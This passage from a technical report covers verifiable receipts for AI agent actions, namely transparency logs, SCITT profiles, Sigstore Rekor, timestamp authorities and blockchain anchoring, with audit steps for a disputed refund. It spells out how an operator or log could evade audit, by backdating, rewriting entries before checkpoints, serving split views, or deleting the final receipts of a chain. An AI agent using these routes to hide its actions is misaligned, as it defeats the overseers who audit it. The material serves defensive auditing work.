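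Suppose a log for agent receipts works this way and has a maximum merge delay of 24 hours. The operator submits a provisional receipt at 10:00 on Monday, gets a promise, and sends the refund a minute later. The log can follow its rules and still not include the receipt until 10:00 on Tuesday, and monitors can't inspect the receipt until it is included. Laurie and colleagues describe the same exposure for certificates, where a bad one can be in use for up to the maximum merge delay before anyone can audit it.

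OpenTimestamps, a free service that uses the Bitcoin blockchain to show when data existed, also makes its users wait for a complete proof. The user's software sends a hash to a server called a calendar, which returns a pending proof. The calendar combines many users' hashes in a Merkle tree and puts the root in a Bitcoin transaction. After the network confirms the transaction, usually within hours, the user's software fetches the missing hashes and completes the proof. Anyone can then check the proof against the blockchain without the calendar.

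A pending proof in OpenTimestamps contains the calendar's address but no signed promise. If the calendar shuts down before the user upgrades the proof, the user cannot complete it and has no evidence that the calendar failed to do its job. Sending the hash to several calendars reduces this risk. A signed certificate timestamp is better in this respect because the user can use it as evidence if the log fails to include the certificate as promised.

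#### When the promise is broken

Once the deadline has passed, a relying party who has only a promise should do the following:

1. Ask the log for an inclusion proof against a checkpoint dated after the deadline.
2. If no proof arrives, look for the receipt in a monitor's full copy of the log. An inclusion proof can't show that an entry is missing, but a complete set of entries can, if it produces the signed root and doesn't include the receipt.
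3. Keep the promise, the checkpoint and the copy of the entries, and send them to the log's witnesses and other users. Together they prove that the log broke its promise.
4. Treat the receipt as never logged. Its other signatures are still worth whatever they were worth before.
5. Submit the receipt to a different log, if it still needs protection from future changes.

The new log can only show that the receipt existed by the time of the new submission. That date is too late to settle a dispute about whether the operator wrote the receipt before the refund. The broken promise contains an earlier date, but the log that issued it has proved unreliable. For a large payment, the operator should wait for the inclusion proof before acting, as Nelson's protocol requires for delegations.

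Asking a log for a proof reveals which entry the relying party is interested in. Laurie and colleagues suggest asking a trusted auditor instead, or requesting proofs for a batch of entries from around the same time.

### SCITT and its meaning of "receipt"

Certificate Transparency logs accept only certificates. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (RFC 9943), by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, extends the idea to signed statements of any kind. It defines the SCITT architecture, mainly for software supply chains. The RFC is a Proposed Standard with IETF consensus, unlike the individual drafts on agent receipts.

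SCITT uses the word "receipt" for what the log gives back, so its vocabulary needs translating:

| Term used here | SCITT's term |
|---|---|
| Operator, when it signs a receipt | Issuer |
| Receipt, in the format SCITT requires | Signed Statement |
| Transparency log and the party that runs it | Transparency Service |
| Log proof | Receipt |
| Receipt with its log proof attached | Transparent Statement |

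If a vendor says that its agent has "a SCITT receipt" for a refund, this means only that a log accepted a statement about the refund. The bank may not have confirmed anything.

To register a statement, the service checks the issuer's signature and applies its registration policy, which sets the rules for accepting entries. It must then add the statement to the log before it returns the log proof. SCITT therefore doesn't have Certificate Transparency's interval between promise and proof, although the submitter may have to wait. The service must also log the policy, so that auditors can later repeat the checks under the rules that applied at the time.

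Unless the policy says otherwise, readers can't assume that log entries appear in the order issuers signed them. An operator could sign a provisional receipt on Monday and register it on Tuesday, after the outcome receipt.

Log proofs must support inclusion, but support for consistency proofs is optional. The architecture forbids the log from showing different histories to different readers, but a reader who has only inclusion proofs can't check this. Birkholz and colleagues also allow a service whose signing key has been stolen to roll its log back to a point before the theft and start issuing new proofs. That may be the best way to recover, but a genuine log proof can then refer to an entry the log no longer contains. Anyone who depends on an entry should keep the full receipt and its proof, and register the receipt again after a rollback.

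### Registering an agent's receipt

*A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) describes how to put an agent's receipt into a SCITT log. This individual Internet-Draft, now in its second version, was cited earlier for its warning about the limits of signed receipts.

The receipt is a JSON record with its own signature and the hash of the previous receipt. For registration, it goes inside a signed envelope in the format that SCITT uses. The envelope names an issuer, on whose behalf the receipt was made, and a subject, which identifies the receipt's chain. Different parties may sign the receipt and the envelope. For example, the operator may sign the refund receipt, and a separate company may sign the envelope and submit it.

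The draft has six rules for a log that accepts these receipts:

1. Verify the envelope's signature with a key that the log has tied to the named issuer.
2. Check the envelope's format, and require the key's identifier to be in the signed part.
3. Confirm that the signed part names both an issuer and a subject.
4. Check that the receipt inside is well formed, and verify its own signature.
5. Confirm that the subject matches the chain identifier inside the receipt.
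6. Decide whether this submitter may register statements for this issuer, and record the policy used. Toraman treats this as guidance because the draft doesn't define such a policy.

The fourth rule stops a trusted submitter from wrapping a forged receipt in a valid envelope. The fifth stops an operator from filing a receipt from one chain under another chain's name, which would give a false history to a reader who searched the log by subject.

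The fourth rule also has a drawback, because the log must refuse to register a receipt if it can't obtain the signer's key. Toraman considered letting the log register the receipt and note that nobody had checked it, but the draft has no field for such a note, so later readers couldn't tell checked receipts from unchecked ones. The draft also provides no way to look up these keys, so each log's operator has to arrange one with the parties that use the log.

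The rules don't require the log to compare a new receipt with earlier ones in the same chain. An operator could therefore sign two receipts with the same sequence number, one for $40 and one for $400, and register both. Both would be visible in the log, but a monitor would have to notice the conflict. Emirdag's profile is stricter because it requires an unbroken chain for registration.

Toraman notes that a log proof shows only that the receipt is in "the view that log served", which may differ from the view other readers got. Someone who receives the proof from the operator and never contacts the log can't detect such a split view. The draft leaves monitoring and consistency proofs to others.

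Toraman's reference implementation doesn't yet add the issuer and subject to the envelope, so a log that follows the standard may reject its receipts. Nobody has published a reproducible demonstration of registering one in an outside log.

### When a company runs its own log

In *AgentLair Now Issues Verifiable Agent Receipts via SCITT*, Pico announces that AgentLair, which sells infrastructure for AI agents, has built a SCITT log for its customers' agent actions. Pico writes that anyone can validate an action's record "without trusting our database", and that a log proof from an independent transparency service counts as proof that an agent acted.

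AgentLair's service isn't independent in that sense. The company writes the original audit entry, and a customer registers the action by sending the entry's identifier. AgentLair also runs the log, on servers rented from Cloudflare, and a checker needs only AgentLair's public key. Every step therefore depends on a single company, even though the format allows for several.

Toraman's draft has a scale for this kind of test. A checker can find that two signatures came from the same key, from different keys under the same administrator, from separate roles in one organisation, or from independent organisations. If the evidence is inconclusive, the result is "unknown". The checker has to compare the keys themselves, because one key can have two names. On this scale, AgentLair's signatures on the record and on the log proof come, at best, from different keys under the same administrator.

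Pico correctly argues that nobody can change entry 42 without changing the root. Pico adds that this would invalidate every later log proof, but AgentLair could edit the entry, rebuild the tree, sign the new root and issue new proofs. The old proofs would still pass an offline check because they also carry AgentLair's signature. Someone could detect the edit only by comparing an old proof or checkpoint with the new tree, and the post mentions no witnesses, monitors or consistency proofs.

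The log is useful to a customer who saves each proof when it arrives, because the customer then has AgentLair's signature on one version of events and can use it if AgentLair later produces another. The new log also fixed a fault in the old one, where actions that ran at the same time could end up in separate hash chains. AgentLair may also be independent in some disputes. For example, a software company's agent might send an email through AgentLair, and a client might then accuse the company of altering its records. The software company doesn't control AgentLair's log. The log is much less useful when the dispute is about AgentLair's own conduct.

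There are two ways to fix a self-run log. Emirdag has an independent "Evidence Custodian" run the log, while the operator only signs the records. Under an IETF draft from August 2026, the operator keeps its own log, but the checkpoints go to a separate witness, which checks that each one is consistent with those before it, then stores or countersigns it. A SCITT log can act as the witness. The second approach is cheaper and more private because the receipts never leave the operator's systems.

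With the second approach, the operator can still rewrite any entry it has added since it last sent out a checkpoint. If it sends one every hour, it can log a refund at 10:05, change the amount at 10:40, and send a checkpoint at 11:00 that passes every check.

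## Anchoring receipts in Sigstore Rekor

An operator that doesn't want to rely on its own log can submit its receipts to a public one, such as Rekor. Rekor is the transparency log of Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software. ArkForge records its receipts there, Figuera uses it as Sello's reference log, and Farley describes how to submit a receipt to it.

Rekor was designed to expose the misuse of software signatures, not to anchor agent receipts. Suppose a thief steals a developer's signing identity and signs a malicious version of a popular program. If users' software rejects signatures that aren't in Rekor, the thief has to log the signature there, where the developer can find it. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes rekor-monitor, a program that alerts developers to such entries. Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available*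 lists Homebrew, PyPI and Maven Central, three large distributors of software packages, among those that have adopted its signatures. According to Sigstore, engineers from Chainguard, GitHub, Google, Red Hat and Stacklok took turns on call for the public service in 2024.

To create a basic entry, called a `hashedrekord`, the submitter sends a file's hash, a signature and the public key or certificate that checks the signature. Rekor verifies the signature and adds the entry. The older version of Rekor then returns the entry's position, an inclusion proof and the "integrated time", which is when the log added the entry according to its own clock. It also returns a signed entry timestamp, which a Sigstore discussion on GitHub describes as the log's signature over the entry, its time, its position and the log's identifier. Rekor never receives the file, so it can't check whether the hash belongs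 to a program, a refund receipt or any file at all.

### From receipt to log entry

Farley's route uses a DSSE envelope (the letters stand for Dead Simple Signing Envelope), a small format that holds a payload, a label for the payload's type and one or more signatures. For a provisional receipt, the steps are:

1. The operator's software signs the receipt in the usual way, over its canonical JSON.
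2. It puts the whole signed receipt into the envelope, with the type label `application/vnd.scopeblind.receipt+json`.
3. It joins the label, the payload and their lengths into one string of bytes, called the pre-authentication encoding, and signs that string.
4. It sends the envelope and the public key to Rekor as a `dsse` entry.
5. Rekor verifies the envelope's signature, adds the entry and returns the proof.
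6. The software saves Rekor's reply with the receipt.

The label in step 3 stops anyone from passing off the same signed bytes as another kind of document. Rekor checks only the envelope's signature, so it will accept a receipt whose own signature is invalid. Toraman's rules for a SCITT log would reject that receipt. Farley lists the Rekor integration as a working proof of concept and says it is meant to prevent operators from backdating receipts.

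The `hashedrekord` type doesn't suit these receipts because of the way Ed25519 signatures work. With ECDSA, another common method, the signer hashes the message and signs the hash, so a log that has only the hash can check the signature. To check an Ed25519 signature, the log must compute

`SHA-512(R || A || M)`

where `R` is the first half of the signature, `A` is the public key and `M` is the full message. A log that has only a hash of `M` can't do this. A variant called Ed25519ph (for "pre-hash") puts `SHA-512(M)` in place of `M`, so the log can complete the check if the submitter sends that hash.

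Farley's format forbids hashing a receipt before signing it, and an ordinary Ed25519 signature fails an Ed25519ph check even with the same key. An operator that wanted a `hashedrekord` entry would therefore need a second signature just for the log. A Sigstore contributor pointed out this requirement to Farley and recommended DSSE instead.

For the newer version of Rekor, up-to-date Sigstore clients now hash the DSSE envelope's pre-authentication encoding and submit the result as a `hashedrekord` entry instead of sending the envelope. Sigstore says this is faster and allows large envelopes. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*, which documents the company's move to the new version, adds that no released version of Sigstore's Go library can verify the older kind of `dsse` entry in that version.

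The new method seems to bring back the Ed25519 problem, because the log again receives only a hash. An operator can avoid this by signing the envelope with an ECDSA key and leaving the Ed25519 signature inside the receipt unchanged. Farley's August 2026 draft still describes the older method.

### Rekor v1 and v2

Sigstore runs Rekor v1 and v2 side by side. According to its *Rekor v2 GA*, when it released v2 in October 2025, it planned to move users over once they had upgraded their software. It later announced that the public service would keep v1 as the default "for the foreseeable future". Version 2 breaks older clients, and the coming switch to quantum-resistant signatures will break them again, so Sigstore would rather not disrupt users twice.

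| | Rekor v1 | Rekor v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Default, in maintenance mode | In production, but users must opt in |
| Entry types | Eleven, including `hashedrekord`, `dsse` and `cose` | `hashedrekord` and `dsse` |
| Search | Best-effort index | None, though Sigstore plans a separate service |
| Inclusion proof | Also available later, on request | Comes with the reply; later, a reader must compute it |
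| Witnesses | Not built in | Built in |
| Time | Integrated time and signed entry timestamp | None |
| Address | One fixed address | A new address for each new log |

Witnessing was not ready when Rekor v2 came out, but Sigstore enabled it a month later in version 2.0.1. That release doesn't establish how many witnesses sign the public log's checkpoints, so a relying party should look for witness signatures on the checkpoint it has.

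Under Rekor v2, an operator has to save the log's reply, because it can't simply request the proof from the log again. It should also save the log's address. NVIDIA expects Sigstore to start a new log every year, while Oversight's *Replacing the Custom Merkle Log with Sigstore Rekor v2* gives an expected interval of about six months. Old logs stay readable but accept no new entries.

Sello fits Rekor v2 badly. Its receipts use COSE, a compact binary format for signed data, and v2 has dropped the COSE entry type. The bank could log a hash of the encrypted receipt, but then the shop couldn't fetch the receipt from the log. The shop would also have trouble finding the entry. Figuera acknowledges that Rekor doesn't index the field where Sello puts the token's hash, and v2 has no index at all.

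### Where the time comes from

Farley and Figuera both rely on a time that only Rekor v1 supplies. Farley writes that the inclusion proof and signed entry timestamp prove that a receipt existed at a specific time, and Figuera uses the integrated time to decide whether a revoked key's receipts still count. Version 2 provides neither the signed entry timestamp nor the integrated time. An operator using v2 needs a signed timestamp in the RFC 3161 format from a separate timestamp authority. NVIDIA's software will not sign to v2 without one, because nobody could then verify when the signature was made.

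Sigstore explains that v1's time comes from Rekor's internal clock, which outsiders can't check, and that it is not part of the data in the Merkle tree. The log's operator could therefore change an entry's time without changing the root. Someone who saved the original signed entry timestamp could prove what time it gave. But the operator could give another reader a different signed timestamp for the same entry, and every inclusion and consistency proof would still pass.

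A timestamp authority signs whatever hash it receives, and Sigstore recommends sending it the hash of the signature rather than of the document. For a receipt, a timestamp on the signature shows when the operator committed itself. If the operator instead timestamps only the receipt's text on Monday and signs it on Friday, the timestamp is genuine but doesn't show when the operator signed.

Sigstore, GitHub, FreeTSA and DigiCert all run public timestamp authorities, and anyone else can set one up. An operator that uses both Sigstore's log and its timestamp authority relies on one organisation for both. It can spread the risk by using a different authority or by using two.

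### What a timestamp proves

An anchor proves that a receipt existed by a certain time, but not that it was new then. A manager could have signed a stack of approvals in January for an operator to anchor one by one in June, and each would have a correct June timestamp.

To show that a receipt is recent, the signer can include a value that nobody could have known earlier, such as the root hash from the log's latest checkpoint. If a receipt contains a root that the log first published at 14:03, and the receipt's signature has a timestamp of 14:05, the signer must have signed it between those times.

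An anchor made after the action can't show that a provisional receipt came first. If the operator sends a refund at 14:05 and submits the day's receipts to Rekor at midnight, the log entry is the same whether the operator wrote the provisional receipt at 14:04 or at 23:50.

Anchoring before the refund is better, but it still requires comparing two clocks. If the timestamp authority records 14:04:58 and the bank records the payment at 14:05:01, a five-second error in either clock could reverse the order. If the customer can accept the delay, the operator can wait a minute between anchoring and paying so that an error this small doesn't affect the order.

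#### Proving the order without a clock

The bank can prove that the provisional receipt existed before the refund order without relying on any clock. The operator includes the receipt's hash in the order, and the bank signs a reply that contains this hash and states that it arrived with the order. Nobody can compute the hash before the receipt exists, so the receipt must have come first.

The wording of the bank's reply matters. If the operator sends the hash the next day and the bank signs "we received this hash", the signature doesn't show whether the receipt came before the refund. If the operator wants evidence it can show to others, the bank also has to sign the hash, not just store it.

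Sello could do this with little change. The bank's receipt already contains a hash of the order it received, so if the order includes the provisional receipt's hash, the bank's signature covers both. If the operator sends the provisional receipt's hash only as an idempotency key in the request's header, the order's hash may not cover it, but the bank could copy it into one of the optional fields that Figuera leaves for the service's own use.

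The method depends on the bank's honesty and works only for services that sign their replies. For other services, the operator needs a timestamp from before the action.

### Revoking a stolen key by log time

Someone who steals a bank's signing key can put any date on a forged receipt. Sello therefore checks revocation against the time the log added the receipt, not the date inside it. The register of public keys gives each revoked key a revocation time, and a checker rejects any receipt signed with that key if the log added the receipt at or after that time.

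Suppose a thief steals the bank's key on 1 June, and the register revokes it from noon on 3 June. The rule gives these results:

| Receipt | Date inside it | Log time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 20 May | 20 May | Accepted |
| Forged and backdated | 20 May | 5 June | Rejected |
| Forged and backdated | 20 May | 2 June | Accepted, wrongly |
| Genuine but slow to reach the log | 3 June, 11:59 | 3 June, 12:01 | Rejected, wrongly |

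The second row is the case Figuera had in mind, where the log time reveals a forgery. A checker who relied only on the date inside the receipt would accept it, because the bank's key was valid on 20 May.

The rule doesn't catch forgeries that reach the log between the theft and the revocation, as the third row shows and Figuera concedes. The register could set the revocation time back to 1 June, but this would invalidate every genuine receipt from the following two days. It would also let a dishonest bank disown a receipt by claiming that the theft happened just before the bank signed it. A checker can catch the forgery in the third row by noticing that a receipt dated 20 May took 13 days to reach the log, but this wouldn't work if the thief had dated it 2 June.

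Farley's draft uses a simpler system: the signer publishes the dates between which each key is valid. The draft doesn't specify which clock a checker should compare with those dates. If the checker uses the date in the receipt, someone who has stolen a key can choose a date within the valid range.

With Rekor v2, Figuera's rule has no log time to use, and a timestamp authority's time isn't an exact replacement. Suppose the thief signs 100 false receipts on 2 June, gets them timestamped at once, and submits them to the log in August. Under the original rule, the checker would reject them all because their log time would be in August. If the checker used the authority's time instead, it would accept them because they were timestamped on 2 June. A thief could privately stockpile forgeries this way before the bank notices the theft.

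Witnesses could close this gap, because their signatures on a checkpoint have timestamps. If a checkpoint from before noon on 3 June covers the receipt and has enough witness signatures, the receipt was in the log in time. The checker would have to require such a checkpoint as well as the authority's timestamp.

### One entry for each receipt, or one for many

Instead of submitting every receipt to Rekor, an operator can build its own Merkle tree from a batch of receipts and submit only the root. Each receipt then needs two proofs, one linking it to the operator's root and another linking that root to Rekor's. For an operator with 10,000 receipts a day, the choice looks like this:

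| | One entry per receipt | One entry per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Entries a day | 10,000 | 24 |
| Delay before the receipt is in the log | A few seconds | Up to an hour |
| Extra proof to store with each receipt | None | About 9 hashes, or 288 bytes |
| What outsiders can see | The number of receipts and their times | One entry an hour |

The public log is free, so the main drawback of submitting entries individually is the wait. Rekor v2 groups submissions before it replies, which takes a few seconds. An agent that waited three seconds before each of 10,000 daily actions would spend 8 hours and 20 minutes a day waiting. Sigstore suggests running submissions in parallel, which helps when the actions don't depend on each other. Oversight's software waits at least 20 seconds for a reply before timing out.

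With batches, as with hourly checkpoints, the operator can rewrite any receipt until it submits the batch, and it can't prove that a provisional receipt preceded the action unless the action waits for the batch. It seems sensible to anchor provisional receipts for payments and deletions one at a time, before the action, and to batch the rest.

Batching also makes the operator responsible for more data. If the operator loses the tree, it can no longer prove that a particular receipt was in the batch, even though the root remains in Rekor. Anyone who may need to rely on a receipt should get a copy of the full proof soon after the batch closes.

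### Permanent public entries

Nobody can remove an entry from Rekor without breaking the log, so an operator should treat everything it submits as permanently public. A `dsse` entry contains hashes, a signature and a public key or certificate, but not the receipt's text. Anyone can count the entries under one key to see how busy the operator is. This is easy because Sigstore also publishes a copy of the whole log as a searchable database.

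Sigstore lets people sign without managing a long-term key by issuing a short-lived certificate tied to an identity, such as an email address. If a manager approves a refund this way and the operator logs the approval, the manager's email address stays in Rekor's public log permanently. A key with no personal details is safer for agent receipts.

The hash of a short receipt could also let an outsider test guesses about its contents. Farley's envelope protects against this because it holds the complete signed receipt, so the outsider would also have to guess the signature, which they can't make without the operator's private key. If the operator put only the unsigned text in the envelope, the receipt would need a secret salt or an unpublished nonce.

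#### Limits of the public service

Rekor's public service aims to be available 99.5 per cent of the time, which allows almost 44 hours of downtime a year. An operator that requires a Rekor entry before paying a refund would have to stop paying refunds during an outage. It could instead accept a timestamp from another authority and submit the receipt to Rekor later.

Monitoring is hard on Rekor v1. NVIDIA's release process uses short-lived certificates, so it has no fixed key to search for. To find any entry made in that process's name, NVIDIA had to read the entire log, and its scan ran about 50 times slower than the log grew. An agent operator with a fixed key can search v1 for that key, but Sigstore doesn't promise that the index is complete. On v2, NVIDIA found that one worker could keep up with the log, because readers can download entries in blocks of 256.

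Sigstore will give a year's notice before it stops accepting entries in Rekor v1. Operators who use v2 need software that automatically gets the current log's address from Sigstore. NVIDIA warns that if this information is out of date, its software may fall back to v1 and log the change only as a warning. Operators should therefore check which version each saved proof comes from before deciding how to verify its time.

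### Private logs and OpenTimestamps

A company can run its own copy of Rekor, with storage on Amazon's or Google's cloud, in a MySQL database or on an ordinary disk. This keeps the number and timing of its receipts private and avoids the public service's downtime. But the company then has AgentLair's problem, and needs either to use outside witnesses or to enter the hashes of its checkpoints in the public Rekor.

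OpenTimestamps, which anchors hashes in Bitcoin, reveals less than Rekor because the user submits only a hash, with no signature or public key, so outsiders can't tell which entries belong to the same operator. A complete proof usually takes some hours, which is fine for a daily batch of outcome receipts but too long for a provisional receipt if a customer is waiting for a refund.

### Agent Flight Recorder

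*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) also anchors records in a blockchain, but its system is designed for agents and meant for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed on a log or notary they both trust.

The recorder creates a record of each action with eight parts: the action that the model proposed, the policy check, any human approval, what ran, what changed, the data the agent drew on, the versions of the software, and who delegated the task. It links the records in a hash chain and groups them into "epochs", for example of 100 actions each. For each epoch it builds a Merkle tree with root M and combines this with the previous epoch's result:

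`R(t) = SHA-256(M(t) || R(t-1))`

A small program on the blockchain stores R along with a hash of the previous R, the epoch's number, the sender's address and the time of the block. If someone deletes an entire epoch from the operator's records, the hash stored for the next epoch no longer matches the epoch before it. Each action's contents stay off the blockchain, encrypted with a separate key, so an operator can show an auditor three actions out of 1,000 without revealing the others. A court that obtained the key for the whole epoch could read everything in it.

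#### Overhead and cost

Recording an action took a median of 48 microseconds in tests with 10,000 simulated actions. This was about 27 microseconds longer than plain JSON logging, which took 20, although the paper presents the full 48 as added time. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per action. The slowest 1 per cent of actions took about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder prepares and signs a blockchain transaction at the end of each epoch. A live system could do this in the background.

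To estimate the price of anchoring, Bindschaedler and colleagues made 100 transactions on a test network and measured the computing work that each required. They then calculated the cost for 100,000 actions at one action per second, both on Ethereum itself and on a layer-2 network, which handles transactions more cheaply and settles them on Ethereum:

| Actions per epoch | Time between anchors | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a layer-2 network |
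|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

These figures assume fixed network prices and an Ethereum price of $2,500. The layer-2 figures are the measured work multiplied by the network's own price, so they leave out the separate fee these networks usually charge for posting data to Ethereum. Even so, the cost per action is very small.

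The time between anchors depends on how busy the agent is. An agent that makes 100 refunds a day would take a day to fill an epoch of 100, and the operator could rewrite any of that day's records before anchoring them. A time limit on each epoch would prevent this but would require more transactions.

#### Detecting changes

Bindschaedler and colleagues also tampered with a log of 10,000 actions at ten different positions. The hash chain alone exposed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed changes to the last action because there was no later entry to reveal them. With Merkle trees, the system caught all ten edits and all ten deletions. When an operator kept two versions of its history, the system detected none of the ten forks without anchoring and all ten with it.

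The results follow more from the design than from the experiment. Each fork failed because the original epoch was already on the blockchain. An operator that altered its records before anchoring them would have passed the same check. The paper also doesn't compare the system with a transparency log or a timestamp authority, so it doesn't show whether a blockchain detects more than Rekor with witnesses.

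A blockchain only partly removes the need for the two sides to agree in advance on whom to trust, though the paper's main argument for using one is that it removes this need. A checker still has to know which blockchain program and which sender's address belong to the operator, and the operator publishes these itself. An operator could anchor two different histories from two addresses, wait for a dispute, and then publish the address whose history suits it better. To prevent this, the shop would have to record the address before the agent starts work, which is also an agreement in advance, though a smaller one than choosing a notary.

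The operator also decides when to anchor. If it learns of a mistake during an epoch, it can hold back the transaction, change the records and blame a slow network. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that an outside party watch for irregular gaps between anchors. Because anchor times are public, the shop could do this itself if it and the operator have agreed how often anchors should appear.

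## What a valid receipt can still hide

The shop's auditor has a finished record of the 4,200-euro refund: a provisional receipt, two outcome receipts, a notary's statement and a proof from a log. She can check all of it on her own computer, and every check can pass even if the customer never got the money or the agent sent it twice.

### Checking a receipt in order

The auditor should work in this order, because the later checks mean little if the earlier ones fail.

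1. Get the public keys of the operator, the notary, the log and its witnesses from somewhere other than the receipt. If a key is unavailable, the signature is unchecked, which is not a sign of forgery.
2. Convert the operator's receipts to canonical form and check the signature on each. A failure means that someone changed the bytes, that a different key signed them, or that the auditor's software rebuilt them wrongly.
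3. Hash the provisional receipt and compare the result with the hash in the outcome receipt. Do the same for the refund order and the action hash. If either differs, the reported result belongs to some other intention or order.
4. Check the notary's signature, confirm that the signed text contains this receipt's hash, and read what the notary claims to have observed. If this check fails, only the operator's own word remains.
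5. Recompute the log's root from the inclusion proof. If it doesn't match the root in the checkpoint, nobody has shown that the receipt is in the log. The proof may just belong to an older checkpoint, so the auditor should ask for a new one.
6. Check the log's signature on the checkpoint and count the witnesses' signatures. If there are too few, the log may have shown other readers a different history.
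7. Compare the outside timestamps with the time of the action. If the earliest outside evidence of the provisional receipt is later than the action, the operator may still have been honest, but it can't prove that the receipt came first.

The second check can easily reject genuine receipts. Farley allows two receipt layouts. In the newer one, the signature covers a separate block of contents, and in the older one it covers the whole receipt except the signature itself. If the auditor's software applies the wrong rule, a genuine receipt fails. Farley's 24-hour limit applies only to receipts that someone presents as current permission, so an auditor who applied it to last year's records would wrongly reject them all.

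Toraman has a good general rule for failures: a fault in one object must not be treated as a finding about another. If the notary's signature is invalid, the auditor has found a fault in the notary's statement but has not shown that the operator's receipt is forged.

To apply the procedure to the refund, assume the notary was a timestamping company that signed only a statement that it received record e8b1 at 10:06. The operator then entered e8b1 in a log, and three of the log's five witnesses signed a checkpoint at 10:07. The auditor has all the keys.

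| Check | Finding | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's signatures | Valid on 6d2f, b3d0 and e8b1 | The operator made these claims |
| Link | e8b1 contains 6d2f, which contains a17c, the order's hash | The reported success refers to this order |
| Notary's signature | Valid, and covers e8b1 | The success report existed by 10:06 |
| Inclusion proof | Leads to the log's root | e8b1 is in the log |
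| Witnessed checkpoint | Three of five signatures | A conflicting history would need at least one corrupt witness |
| Time | The earliest outside evidence of 6d2f is from 10:06 | Nothing about whether 6d2f existed before the payment at 10:00:02 |

If the operator had obtained a timestamp on 6d2f before sending the order, the record would pass all seven checks, but none of them would show that the bank paid. The only evidence of payment is the hash of the bank's reply in the operator's receipt, and the operator could have written that reply itself.

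### Cutting the end off a chain

The auditor also needs to know whether she has all the receipts. Say the agent's chain for the day has ten. Receipts 9 and 10 together record a second 4,200-euro refund, which the agent sent to the same customer by mistake. The operator deletes both and gives the auditor the other eight.

If someone deletes every receipt after the eighth, the remaining eight still verify. Their signatures are valid, receipts 2 to 8 each contain the hash of the one before, and the sequence numbers run from 1 to 8 without a gap. Receipt 8 contains no reference to receipt 9, which didn't exist when the operator signed receipt 8, so it looks the same as the last receipt in a complete chain of eight. Deleting receipts doesn't require a key, so anyone who can delete files from the operator's disk can do it.

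Deleting a receipt from the middle, by contrast, would leave a broken link. Farley warns that people easily mistake this protection for proof that a chain is complete. He adds that the receipt an operator would most like to hide is usually the most recent one.

To expose the cut, the auditor needs a signed statement of how many receipts the chain had at some moment and the hash of the last one. It is called a head statement here. (Toraman's name for it is "checkpoint", which here means a log's own statement of its size and root.) With a head statement that gives ten receipts and the hash of receipt 10, the auditor would find the following:

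| Receipts she has | Links between them | Comparison with the head statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Intact | Matches |
| 1 to 3 and 6 to 10 | Broken at receipt 6 | Last hash matches, but two receipts are missing |
| 1 to 8 | Intact | Two receipts are missing and the last hash differs |

The head statement is useless if the operator stores it beside the receipts. Whoever deletes receipts 9 and 10 can delete the statement too, and the auditor again has eight valid receipts and no sign that any are missing. The operator can also sign a new statement for only eight receipts. A head statement constrains the operator only once a copy is somewhere the operator can't change it, such as the shop's own files, a notary's records or a transparency log. Farley leaves that choice to each deployment. Under his rules, a checker without a head statement must not call the receipts complete and should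 report only that they are intact.

Even a copy held by the shop doesn't protect receipts written since the last statement, so the shop should agree with the operator on a schedule for statements and watch for any that don't arrive.

### Toraman's rules for chains

Toraman gives head statements an exact format: a version, the chain's identifier, the highest sequence number, the hash of that receipt, a time and a signature. A checker then reports on the end of the chain in one of three ways:

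- Answered: the head statement is valid and refers to this chain, so the checker has compared it with the receipts.
- Unanswered: nobody supplied a head statement.
- Unusable: the head statement is malformed, refers to another chain, or has a signature that the checker can't confirm. Whether the end is missing remains unknown.

When the comparison shows a conflict, the checker must not name a cause, because the operator may have deleted two receipts, signed two different histories, or made a mistake. An older head statement is not a conflict. For example, if it covers receipt 8 and the auditor has ten receipts, with number 8 unchanged, the chain has grown since the statement was made.

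Head statements in Toraman's format never expire, so an operator can delete receipts 9 and 10 and supply the genuine statement it signed after receipt 8. The checker finds a match and reports the question as answered. Toraman says deployments that need recent statements should set a maximum age. This stops a stranger from reusing an old statement, but the operator can still sign a new one covering only the first eight receipts. The auditor is safe only if someone outside the operator's control received a statement before the deletion.

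If a checker trusts several keys but has no list of which agent uses which key, anyone holding one of those keys can also cut the chain and sign a head statement for the shorter version. With such a list, the checker accepts a head statement only if the signing key belongs to the agent that opened the chain. If several agents share the chain, the statement still doesn't guarantee that the chain includes the other agents' latest receipts.

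Toraman's own software doesn't yet follow these rules. It returns the same verdict for a chain that has grown and for one that conflicts with its head statement. It also counts a head statement it can't authenticate as a finding against the receipts, so anyone who can supply a bad file could make a genuine chain look suspect.

Toraman also lists six faults that a checker can find only by comparing receipts with each other. Each receipt may be valid alone.

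| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Broken link | Receipt 6 contains the hash of a receipt that is missing |
| Repeated sequence number | Two receipts have the number 7, one for $40 and one for $400 |
| Gap | The numbers jump from 5 to 7, or the first receipt is missing |
| Mixed chains | A receipt from the email agent's chain is among the refunds |
| Mixed customers | One chain contains receipts for two of the operator's customers |
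| Changed key | The refund agent's receipts use one key up to number 8 and another from number 9 |

A chain with any of these six faults fails, even if the cause is innocent. For example, two identical copies of receipt 7 probably mean the receipt was sent twice. If there are two different versions of receipt 7, the auditor can detect them by their repeated number only if both arrive. None of the faults concerns dates, so a chain whose timestamps run backwards can still pass.

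The changed-key rule catches an intruder who uses another trusted key to add receipts in the refund agent's name, but not one who adds them under a new agent's name, because the format doesn't restrict which agents may write to a chain. The rule also requires an operator to start a new chain whenever it replaces a key. The operator could use that change to drop receipts from the end of the old chain, so the shop should get a final head statement before each change.

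Registering receipts in a log does not guarantee that an auditor will notice a cut-off chain. The abstract of Toraman's June 2026 version presented registration as a way to deal with both split views and cut-off chains, but the August version no longer includes this claim. An operator can withhold receipts 9 and 10 along with their log proofs, and an auditor who never contacts the log won't notice. If she searches the log herself, she can find the missing receipts, provided that the operator submitted them and the log returns every match.

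### A log that returns only some receipts

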